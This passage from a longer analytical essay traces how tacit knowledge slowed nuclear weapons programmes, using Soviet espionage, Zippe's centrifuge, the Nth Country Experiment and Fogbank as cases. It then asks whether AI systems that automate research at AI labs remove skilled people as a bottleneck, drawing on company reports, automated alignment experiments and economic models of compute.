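A correct description wasn't enough to build the bomb either, because KB-11 had to achieve an even implosion with explosives, detonators and metal parts made in Soviet factories. Its engineers set off more than 100 tons of explosives while developing RDS-1, in dozens of one-ton tests and hundreds of smaller ones. They also had to build instruments that could record what happened inside the charge. In 1947, the laboratory had only 36 researchers and 86 engineers and technicians among its 1,285 employees. Dennis concludes that KB-11's staff had to reinvent the skills the Americans had developed, because they had only Fuchs's documents to work from, without Fuchs himself.

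### How much time did espionage save?

In *Stalin and the Bomb*, his history of the programme, Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. A committee of the US Congress had estimated at least 18 months in 1951, and Kovalchuk and colleagues say about a year. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed much more of the credit for their service, but Khariton and Smirnov disputed this in *The Khariton version*.

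These remain estimates because nobody can observe the programme without its spies, but the order of events narrows the possibilities. In March 1949 the government ordered KB-11's assembly plant to make 20 RDS-1 bombs a year, so the design was evidently settled by then. Plutonium was the last thing to arrive, and the metal works made the plutonium parts for the first bomb only in August, the month of the test.

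The stolen design therefore saved time only to the extent that KB-11 would have finished its own design after August 1949, which it probably would have. If nobody had warned the Soviet designers about spontaneous fission in plutonium, someone would surely have looked for it, because Kurchatov's students had discovered the effect in uranium. But they needed plutonium from a powerful reactor to see how bad the problem was, and the first fuel reached the extraction plant in December 1948. Los Alamos had taken a year to turn implosion from a sideline into a working bomb. A Soviet team that started in early 1949 and worked at the same speed would have finished in early 1950, a delay of about half a year. At half the speed, the delay would have been about a year and a half, until early 1951.

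Intelligence also affected the supply of plutonium. It encouraged Kurchatov to choose plutonium in 1943, when his laboratory had almost no uranium to test the idea. Had he put enriched uranium first, the bomb would have had to wait for enrichment plants, which were even further behind schedule. But the Smyth Report would have corrected that mistake in 1945, so the choice can't be credited entirely to secret intelligence. A reasonable estimate is that everything the spies supplied saved one to two years, though this depends heavily on how good the Soviet designers were.

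The Soviet designers' next bomb suggests that they were very good. In September 1951, KB-11 tested RDS-2, a bomb of its own design. It was considerably lighter than RDS-1, the copy of the American bomb, and exploded with the force of about 38,000 tons of TNT, compared with 22,000 for RDS-1. The designers had already worked on an improved bomb while they were copying the American one, but they tested the copy first because they knew the design worked. RDS-2 shows that they understood what they had copied, though it doesn't prove that they could have produced an original bomb by 1949, since they had learned a great deal from making the copy.

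Britain had Fuchs himself until his arrest in 1950, and several other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it didn't test a bomb until 1952. Chernyshev quotes the British scientist Henry Tizard as saying, "We knew everything in 1945." Britain had more of the know-how than the Soviet Union, but it devoted far fewer people and much less money to its programme.

### Why Groves expected to have twenty years

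General Groves thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. One of his two main reasons, according to War on the Rocks, was his low opinion of Soviet industry. He had seen how much American industry had contributed, and didn't believe Soviet industry could give its scientists the support they needed.

The other was uranium. Groves thought that the world had little of it and that the West could buy most of the supply. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. He had already tried to keep German uranium from the Soviets. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone, and American aircraft bombed the Auergesellschaft plant near Berlin on his orders.

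Share of the world's uranium supply was the wrong measure, because a country needs a certain number of tons to fill its first reactors, however much its rivals have. Prospectors also find more of a mineral when a government suddenly wants it badly, and by the early 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies were working deposits that earlier surveys had missed or ignored. Groves had in effect assumed that nothing could replace rich ore, but Stalin made do with poor ore by using hundreds of thousands of miners.

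American intelligence made a milder version of the same mistake. In October 1946, the agency that became the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that analysts had by then realized their figures for Soviet uranium reserves were too low. They raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union could make but didn't bring forward their forecast date for the first one. They repeated the forecast on August 24, 1949, five days before the test.

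A June 1947 report came closest to predicting the date of the first Soviet test. It estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 430 tons of uranium. That was more than twice what F-1 and the production reactor needed, so even the analysts' own figure allowed for a first bomb. In the report's worst case, a small Soviet reactor had just started and progress from there would match the American pace, which put the earliest bomb in January 1950. The method was excellent, but F-1 had been running since December 1946. With that starting date, the same calculation gives July 1949, a month before the actual test.

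Better evidence had been available. An engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can turn uranium compounds into metal, and in mid-1947 shipping papers showed three railway wagons of it leaving for Riehl's plant at Elektrostal. Each month's 30 tons could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal, a rate that would fill the production reactor in ten weeks. Steury reports that analysts trusted the prewar geological surveys instead. The surveys looked like hard science and agreed with what most people in Washington already believed about Soviet industry.

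### German enrichment experts and the centrifuge

The Soviet Union was short of specialists in 1945. Its main institutes employed about 340 physicists, of whom 140 worked on nuclear problems, and it had just over 100 radiochemists. In a 1957 assessment, *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, the CIA considered this too few for an independent programme. The roughly 250 German specialists who eventually took part were therefore a large addition at first. But by 1949 Soviet universities were training 760 specialists a year for the programme, and in 1950 they trained 1,200.

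Apart from Riehl's team, the most important Germans worked on enrichment at laboratories near Sukhumi on the Black Sea. They helped develop the technology for the first gaseous diffusion plant, but the plant produced no highly enriched uranium until November 1949, and Holloway says that useful supplies came in 1951. The Sukhumi scientists therefore contributed little to the first bomb but a lot to the later arsenal. Max Steenbeck, one of the best known, said that "all talk that Germans have designed the bomb for the Soviets is nonsense." Oleynikov largely agrees, and concludes that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the Germans, but not as soon.

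Steenbeck's own project, a practical centrifuge of the kind wartime teams had failed to build, mattered most in the long run. His group began with long tubes that spun faster than the speeds at which they vibrate most violently. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer captured by Soviet forces, helped turn the idea into a shorter, simpler machine. Its thin tube stood on a needle, and a magnet steadied the top, so there was very little friction. Soviet engineers continued the work and began using centrifuges to enrich uranium in 1958. The machines needed a tenth to a twentieth of the energy that gaseous diffusion used.

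Soviet officials kept German specialists away from secret work for a while before sending them home, hoping their knowledge would go out of date. An AI lab's six-month non-compete clause works on the same idea. The National Security Archive describes DRAGON, a British and American intelligence programme to work out which Germans were in the Soviet project and when they would return.

Zippe left in 1956 without any drawings. He soon discovered that Western researchers had nothing as good as the centrifuge he had helped to build, and between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia, largely from memory. The waiting period had failed because he still knew how to make the centrifuge work and the West hadn't worked it out in the meantime.

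Zippe's research then spread through both people and documents. He returned to Germany and continued to develop centrifuges, and his work led to the machines of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had access to Urenco's technology through his job in the Netherlands, took it to Pakistan. Zippe had also written a report on his Virginia machine in 1960, and Carrigan notes that the specifications in it later helped Iraqi scientists who had never worked with him.

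## How much of the bomb designers' knowledge could not be written down?

Zippe carried his skill with centrifuges to the West in his head. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked what would happen if everyone with similar knowledge of nuclear weapons died without passing it on. In a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), they argue that physics textbooks would survive but much of the designers' skill would not. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, a country that wanted one would have to reinvent much of that skill. They think the world could "uninvent" the bomb in this qualified sense.

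### What the designers said about their work

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By then designers relied on computer programs, called codes, of up to a million lines. The codes were approximations, and designers adjusted them to fit the results of past tests. They thought a prediction was "pretty good" if the actual force of an explosion came within 25% of it. Between 10 and 30% of American tests investigated the physics rather than trying out a particular weapon.

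Designers filled the remaining gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which changes to a weapon would matter. One of them tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of experienced American designers in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70. If a career lasts thirty years, a laboratory that stops recruiting for ten years loses about a third of its designers, and then needs up to ten more years to train their replacements.

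The factories depended on judgement too. For each type of weapon, they sent Livermore 150 to 200 reports a month about parts with nicks or scratches, and designers decided which were good enough to use. In one metal-bonding process, the human eye was better than any instrument at detecting whether a surface was clean. MacKenzie and Spinardi also quote a statement that the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy.

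These people had a reason to stress judgement, because its importance was an argument against a nuclear test ban, which threatened their work. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered. The computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes, didn't deny it either. A more serious limitation is that most of the interviewees had designed very compact weapons, in which a small error could cause failure. Heavier and simpler bombs tolerate larger errors, so a country building its first one may need much less of this skill.

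### Countries that started with someone else's work

If documents were enough, later countries should have built the bomb faster than the first. The table measures time from the start of serious development, using MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, several of which are approximate.

| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Known help with bomb design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists |
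| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Over 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A little Soviet data |
| Israel | 1957 | 1968 | 11 | Uncertain |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

Every later programme took longer than the Manhattan Project. This is weak evidence about design skill, though, because each country also had to obtain fissile material, and none spent as freely as the United States.

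The British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory and could list the bomb's components clearly. But none of them had worked on everything, and their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy". In 1944 planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment, including its weapons work, to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the British programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team also had to change the design it had meant to copy, partly because it thought the American way of loading a complete bomb onto an aircraft was unsafe.

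Livermore's early failures are a better test, since the laboratory didn't have to make its own fissile material. It opened in 1952 with access to all of Los Alamos's written records, but few of its staff had designed a weapon, and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Its first two bombs fizzled in 1953, one so badly that the tower holding it was still standing. It didn't have a successful test until March 1955. The failures were partly due to Livermore's choice to try an unusual design instead of repeating what Los Alamos knew would work.

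Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested Chinese bomb design and still needed several years to master it. An American official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1995, every country that had tested a bomb after the United States had succeeded the first time. This counts against the whole argument, and they admit that it is hard to reconcile with the idea that bomb design is a purely local craft. However, North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell far short of its planned force. Building a hydrogen bomb also seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge than building an atomic one. Three of the four countries that followed the United States in moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than it had.

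### Three physicists and a library

In May 1964, Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether people with no weapons experience could design a bomb from published sources. The "Nth country" was whichever small nation might next acquire nuclear weapons. Livermore recruited David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics, and Robert Selden joined them the following spring. They had to produce a credible design for a bomb powerful enough to matter militarily. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had no training in how materials flow under extreme pressure or how neutrons spread through them.

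The physicists could read anything unclassified. If they wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they had to request it in writing, and Livermore's staff gave them the results without volunteering advice. The organizers said they would answer the question asked but would not tell the physicists if they were on the wrong track.

The three chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a harder problem than a uranium gun, which they thought they could have designed much sooner. The experiment was supposed to last a year, but they submitted their design in December 1966, after two and a half years of mostly part-time work totaling about three person-years. Writing the report took between six months and almost half of that effort.

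The physicists designed the bomb but did not build it. Livermore told them to assume that it had been tested, and gave them hypothetical results. The design and its calculated explosive force are still secret, but the laboratory disclosed that the experiment had succeeded.

Three beginners therefore designed a workable atomic bomb with less effort than it took to train one professional designer. This is strong evidence that designing a basic bomb no longer required an apprenticeship. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the physicists said they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research on shock waves, explosives and reactors. Los Alamos had worked out much of its physics by trial and error, but by 1964 a good library contained much of what had once been scarce expertise.

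But the rules left out most of the work that had troubled earlier programmes. The physicists didn't have to obtain plutonium, shape it, cast explosives without flaws, make the parts fit together or run a laboratory. When they asked for an experiment, they got results from senior staff who had spent years learning to make such measurements. A small country would have had to make the measurements itself and work out which were wrong.

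A real country also couldn't have asked Livermore whether its design would work. The laboratory could assess a bomb on paper because it had corrected its codes against many real explosions. Without such codes, the country would have had to trust its own calculations or test the bomb.

In some ways the experiment was harder than a real programme. Frank thought the physicists had missed the vital experience of defending their ideas to colleagues with different backgrounds. The designers pointed out that in a real programme they would have learned from building the device and could have changed it as they did.

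The physicists were confident that their atomic bomb would work without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. They added that they had felt much the same about atomic bombs early in the experiment, so further study might change their minds. They also guessed that China might test a hydrogen bomb within about a year, and China tested one in 1967.

### How the United States lost a recipe

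Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the navy's W76. The government stopped making it and decided in the early 1990s to dismantle the plant. In 2000 the government decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish the W76. By then almost all the institutional knowledge was gone, according to a 2009 Los Alamos article summarized in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

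The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported in May 2009 that the new workers couldn't reproduce the properties of Fogbank batches made in the 1970s and 1980s. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, the government built a new $50 million plant, made small quantities at a temporary site, and developed a less hazardous substitute in case both failed. Production succeeded in spring 2008, eight years after the decision to restart.

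The Los Alamos article traced the trouble to an impurity that the finished product needed. The original raw material had contained it, but modern purification removed it. The original workers had made good Fogbank without knowing that it depended on the impurity, so even a careful record of what they believed they were doing could have left it out.

The agency in charge, the National Nuclear Security Administration, denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had needed to rebuild a complex process from scratch and that retirements had "further complicated" the task. The GAO had concluded that the agency lost the knowledge because it kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. In both accounts, the people who knew the process were gone. The agency's denial is hard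 to reconcile with eight years of work on a material it had made before.

Bad management was still partly to blame. The agency had a plan for dealing with problems in Fogbank production but didn't carry it out properly. The Arms Control Association attributes the delay to an unrealistic schedule, disagreements over safety and poor oversight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the GAO's findings show mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise. Both explanations can be true, because a well-run agency would have recorded more, kept some of the old staff, or started the work earlier.

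Fogbank supports the idea that an institution can forget within about ten years how to make its own product. It also suggests that such a loss may not last. The agency recovered the process because it had money, could call on other expert laboratories, and could compare new batches with old ones. Hugging Face found the fault in SmolLM3 in a similar way, by comparing the new model with saved copies of its predecessor.

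### How long could forgetting last?

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to expect too much from uninvention. A country that tried later would know the bomb is possible. It could learn related skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. And it might find a cruder way to build a bomb than any government has used.

The last possibility is the hardest to judge because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried it. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned that a small group with stolen fissile material could make a crude bomb from ordinary equipment. Edward Teller called the garage-built bomb a myth. Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis, which held that the group would need experienced people from several fields.

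For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme without stopping it. They think uninvention would also require control of fissile material and governments that no longer wanted the bomb. The delay might give other countries time to notice the programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, notes that American intelligence knew a good deal even about South Africa's small secret programme. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) extends the idea by treating a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs, all of which a country would have to take apart to make disarmament last.

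Skill can also decay in a laboratory that stays open. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and interviewees remembered that younger staff came to trust the codes more as older colleagues left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. At a meeting in 1993, a Los Alamos veteran predicted that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". Without tests to prove them wrong, people may stay confident even as their judgement declines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devotes an issue of its magazine to preserving weapons knowledge and finding new ways to teach it.

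### Missing skills or bad management?

Dennis, writing for intelligence analysts, reaches a conclusion close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's. He expects a country without tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but to succeed eventually if it is determined. The delay gives diplomacy and sanctions more time to work.

Dennis also stresses that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. Later entrants may be able to buy equipment that does what pioneers had to learn to do themselves. When biologists first learned to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. Physicists who wanted to build an early cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley. Companies can now order an accelerator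 from a supplier.

Iraq's programme shows that buying equipment isn't enough to build a bomb. It began in the mid-1970s, searched the published literature thoroughly, and acquired specialized furnaces, test equipment and useful computer programs from Western companies. By 1991 it had at least five bomb designs on paper, but none was finished and practical, and it hadn't enriched enough uranium. An Israeli air raid had destroyed a reactor in 1981. MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite a judgement that the programme's greatest weakness was a "lack of skilled personnel".

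Countries more often solve that problem by training their own people than by recruiting foreigners. Carrigan found that successful programmes usually sent scientists to foreign nuclear laboratories and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mostly in peaceful uses of nuclear energy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would move to countries such as Libya and North Korea, but they did not go there in large numbers. Those governments had paid little attention to the foreign students arriving in Russia, which trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactors.

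Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that people negotiate tacit knowledge within their organizations, and he questions the picture of it as a fixed stock inside experts' heads. The reports about scratched parts fit this view. Livermore could have tried to write rules for acceptable scratches, but it sent each case to a designer. Whether such knowledge gets written down depends partly on who has the authority to decide and whether anyone will pay for the writing. An organization facing the loss of its experts could therefore make more of their knowledge explicit than it needed to before, though Fogbank shows that it can't record what its experts don't know. A new organization has to reach its own agreement on what is good enough, but it doesn't have to recover exactly what the old experts knew.

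The political scientist Jacques Hymans explains slow programmes differently. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that political leaders in many later programmes bullied their scientists, interfered in technical decisions and rewarded loyalty over competence. By his count, successful projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and those that began later took about 17. The seven pre-1970 programmes in the table average 6.7 years, close to his figure. Countries that started later could read more and buy better equipment, so they should have finished faster if missing knowledge had been the main obstacle. Stricter export controls probably account for some of the slowdown, but they don't explain why well-funded programmes wasted so much of their resources.

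Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), a study of Iraq and Libya, puts more weight on the weakness of the state. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had less control over their nuclear programmes than outsiders assumed, because they lacked institutions that could plan the work and check its progress. Iraq had many more capable scientists than Libya and came much closer to a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network promised Libya a complete system, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. He thinks that if it had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked.

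Bad management and missing skills are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. A country that can't copy a skill has to learn it through repeated failure, and people who fear punishment hide their failures. The Iranian engineers whose centrifuges flew apart had to admit that something was wrong before they could discover that the technicians needed gloves. Poor managers would do less damage if they had complete and accurate instructions. Without such instructions, good managers can't supply the missing knowledge at once, but they can shorten the time it takes to find it.

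### When tacit knowledge slows a follower most

The length of that search depends heavily on how long each attempt takes. If a follower makes its attempts one at a time,

delay = number of attempts × time per attempt.

Suppose that a published method leaves out twenty details, and that a follower needs three attempts to get each one right. At one day per attempt, the sixty attempts take two months. At two months per attempt, they take ten years. Tacit knowledge therefore slows a follower most when:

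- experienced workers can't say what makes the product good, and nobody can measure it before use;
- attempts are slow, expensive or forbidden, so mistakes take a long time to find;
- the follower can't hire experienced people, send its own people to learn beside them, or borrow similar skills from another industry;
- no supplier yet sells equipment or software that does the skilled part of the work;
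- the follower needs to match the leader's performance, because a cruder version that tolerates mistakes would be of little use;
- staff have reason to hide failures, so the organization doesn't learn from them.

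## If AI systems do the research, are skilled people still scarce?

Tacit knowledge does little to slow a competitor trying to catch up once a supplier sells a machine that does the skilled work. AI labs are trying to build such a machine for their own research, and the coding tools they sell already do part of that work.

### What AI systems do inside the labs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. When the company surveyed 130 members of its research teams in March, their median estimate was that they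 produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the company's research organization. Until June, the agents had worked less than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. That is more than Anthropic spends on its average employee, although OpenAI presumably pays less than the public price for its own models.

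OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown a lot, so AI agents may not be the main reason. The agents still need supervision. More than half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

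Both companies want to automate much more. OpenAI says it now has an AI "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic wants to "close the loop", so that its models design and train their own successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark sees a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

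Faster staff don't speed up AI progress by the same factor. If people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*].

If people still have to do 10% of the work at their current speed and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research goes 5.3 times as fast. However fast the AI gets, research can't go more than ten times as fast while people do that 10%. Human review already slows work at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

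Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power *a*, Anthropic's figure implies that *a* is 0.19 and Redwood Research's implies 0.43. They disagree about how much research labour contributes to progress, as well as how much AI adds to that labour.

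### Claude against 28 researchers

Alignment research aims to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested in August 2026 whether Claude could do some of this research alone. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

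For each fault, five Claude agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. Agents weren't allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers, and a method counted only if it didn't significantly harm the model's general abilities.

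The 28 human researchers each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running all five agents for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

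The comparison favoured Claude, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't see their scores and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, which Anthropic contrasts with 20% for human researchers. But the 20% is an average over six people's methods, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The check on general abilities could also miss a drop of about 11 points, and the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases.

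A second experiment is better evidence on whether the agents needed experienced people. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which Claude chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's choice of starting point had no detectable benefit, at least for problems with a clear score and cheap experiments.

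AI systems have also outperformed skilled people in other tests with a fixed goal. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic, two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weaker supervisor. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

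### Deciding what is worth doing

AI does worse when there is no score to improve. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

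That left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that winner 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

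TASTE shows that models can't predict which proposals experienced researchers will prefer. It doesn't prove that those researchers have good judgement, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before the discussions and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

Anthropic ran its own test using real research sessions whose outcomes were known. It took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestions of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, above the researchers' choices 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A lab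 that always followed Claude's advice would therefore avoid some mistakes but also give up many good decisions.

AI agents also tend to reuse existing ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed methods to reduce sycophancy, and 98% of them relied on one published technique, which retrains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When an AI judge accepted only methods it rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for human ideas. In a separate audit, the novel method did worse on sycophancy, although requiring novelty produced a much better method for power seeking. Novelty alone is therefore a poor guide to which ideas are worth pursuing.

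### More research workers, the same chips

If AI makes research labour plentiful, labs may run short of compute instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an economic model to examine when that would happen. The model divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to progress, and extra work on one can't fully make up for neglecting another. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of compute.

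Progress eventually stalls if AI improves only in efficiency or only in capability. If AI gets more efficient but no more capable, it does an enormous amount of work on some tasks while people struggle to keep up with the rest. A lab whose AI gets more capable but no more efficient has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

Tadepalli's formula can also show when the bottleneck would move from people to compute. Suppose AI supplies 3.1 days of work for each human day, as at OpenAI, and each of those days is worth as much as a researcher's on the tasks AI can do. The table uses Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Because the models don't change, 10% more AI labour requires 10% more compute to run them.

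| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research output (people alone = 1) | Gain from 10% more people | Gain from 10% more AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 4.0 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.4% | 7.6% |

The bottleneck shifts from people to compute once AI can do about 61% of the tasks. OpenAI's place in this table is uncertain because a day of an agent's work may be worth far less or far more than a day of a researcher's.

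Tadepalli also estimates whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more chips or people. For that to happen, each doubling of past research effort must at least double both the efficiency of AI labour and the amount of research that would be possible if AI labour were unlimited. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for the amount of research possible, so both conditions hold, but the first only barely. Allowing for uncertainty in the data, both hold in 49% of simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which suggests that the cost of running AI researchers is more likely to limit progress than the tasks only people can do.

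But the capability estimate depends on a questionable source. Tadepalli infers how quickly AI takes over research from the length of tasks it can complete, and uses 96 tasks from a test suite to represent research work. Each doubling in task length automates 60% of the work still left to people on the central estimate, and 30% at the low end of the range. Test suites consist of tasks that someone has already defined, so they provide little evidence of whether AI can choose what to study.

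The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which is what most labs use their research compute for. Including it could make compute the bottleneck sooner, but only if extra labour can't easily replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of how easily it can do so lead to very different results. Suppose a lab starts with compute and labour equally important, and AI multiplies its labour by ten. Then 10% more research compute would raise its research effort by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, but by about 9% if it is 0.5.

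OpenAI's experience in August suggests that its researchers had plenty of work waiting for chips. OpenAI restricted where they could run its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, though this work may have been less valuable. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

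### What human judgement is still worth

Automation could instead raise the value of the people who decide what the agents do. Suppose one research director picks experiments that succeed 30% of the time and another picks ones that succeed 20% of the time. At a lab that runs ten experiments a week, the better director gets one more success than the other. If agents let the lab run 1,000 a week, the better director gets 100 more. Growing compute budgets raise the pay of exceptional researchers for the same reason.

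This only works if AI remains worse at choosing, if one person can direct many more experiments without choosing less carefully, and if some people really are better at choosing than others. The tests of judgement support the first condition for now. The second is already getting harder to meet. Anthropic says its staff come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, and human code review has become a bottleneck. The low agreement among TASTE's researchers casts some doubt on the third.

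Good choices also matter less when experiments take little compute. Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods in about 75 chip-hours, so a poor starting idea wasted little. Even a small model like SmolLM3 needed more than 3,000 times as much compute for its main training run. A lab can't try 150 versions of a run that size, and someone still has to decide which one to start.

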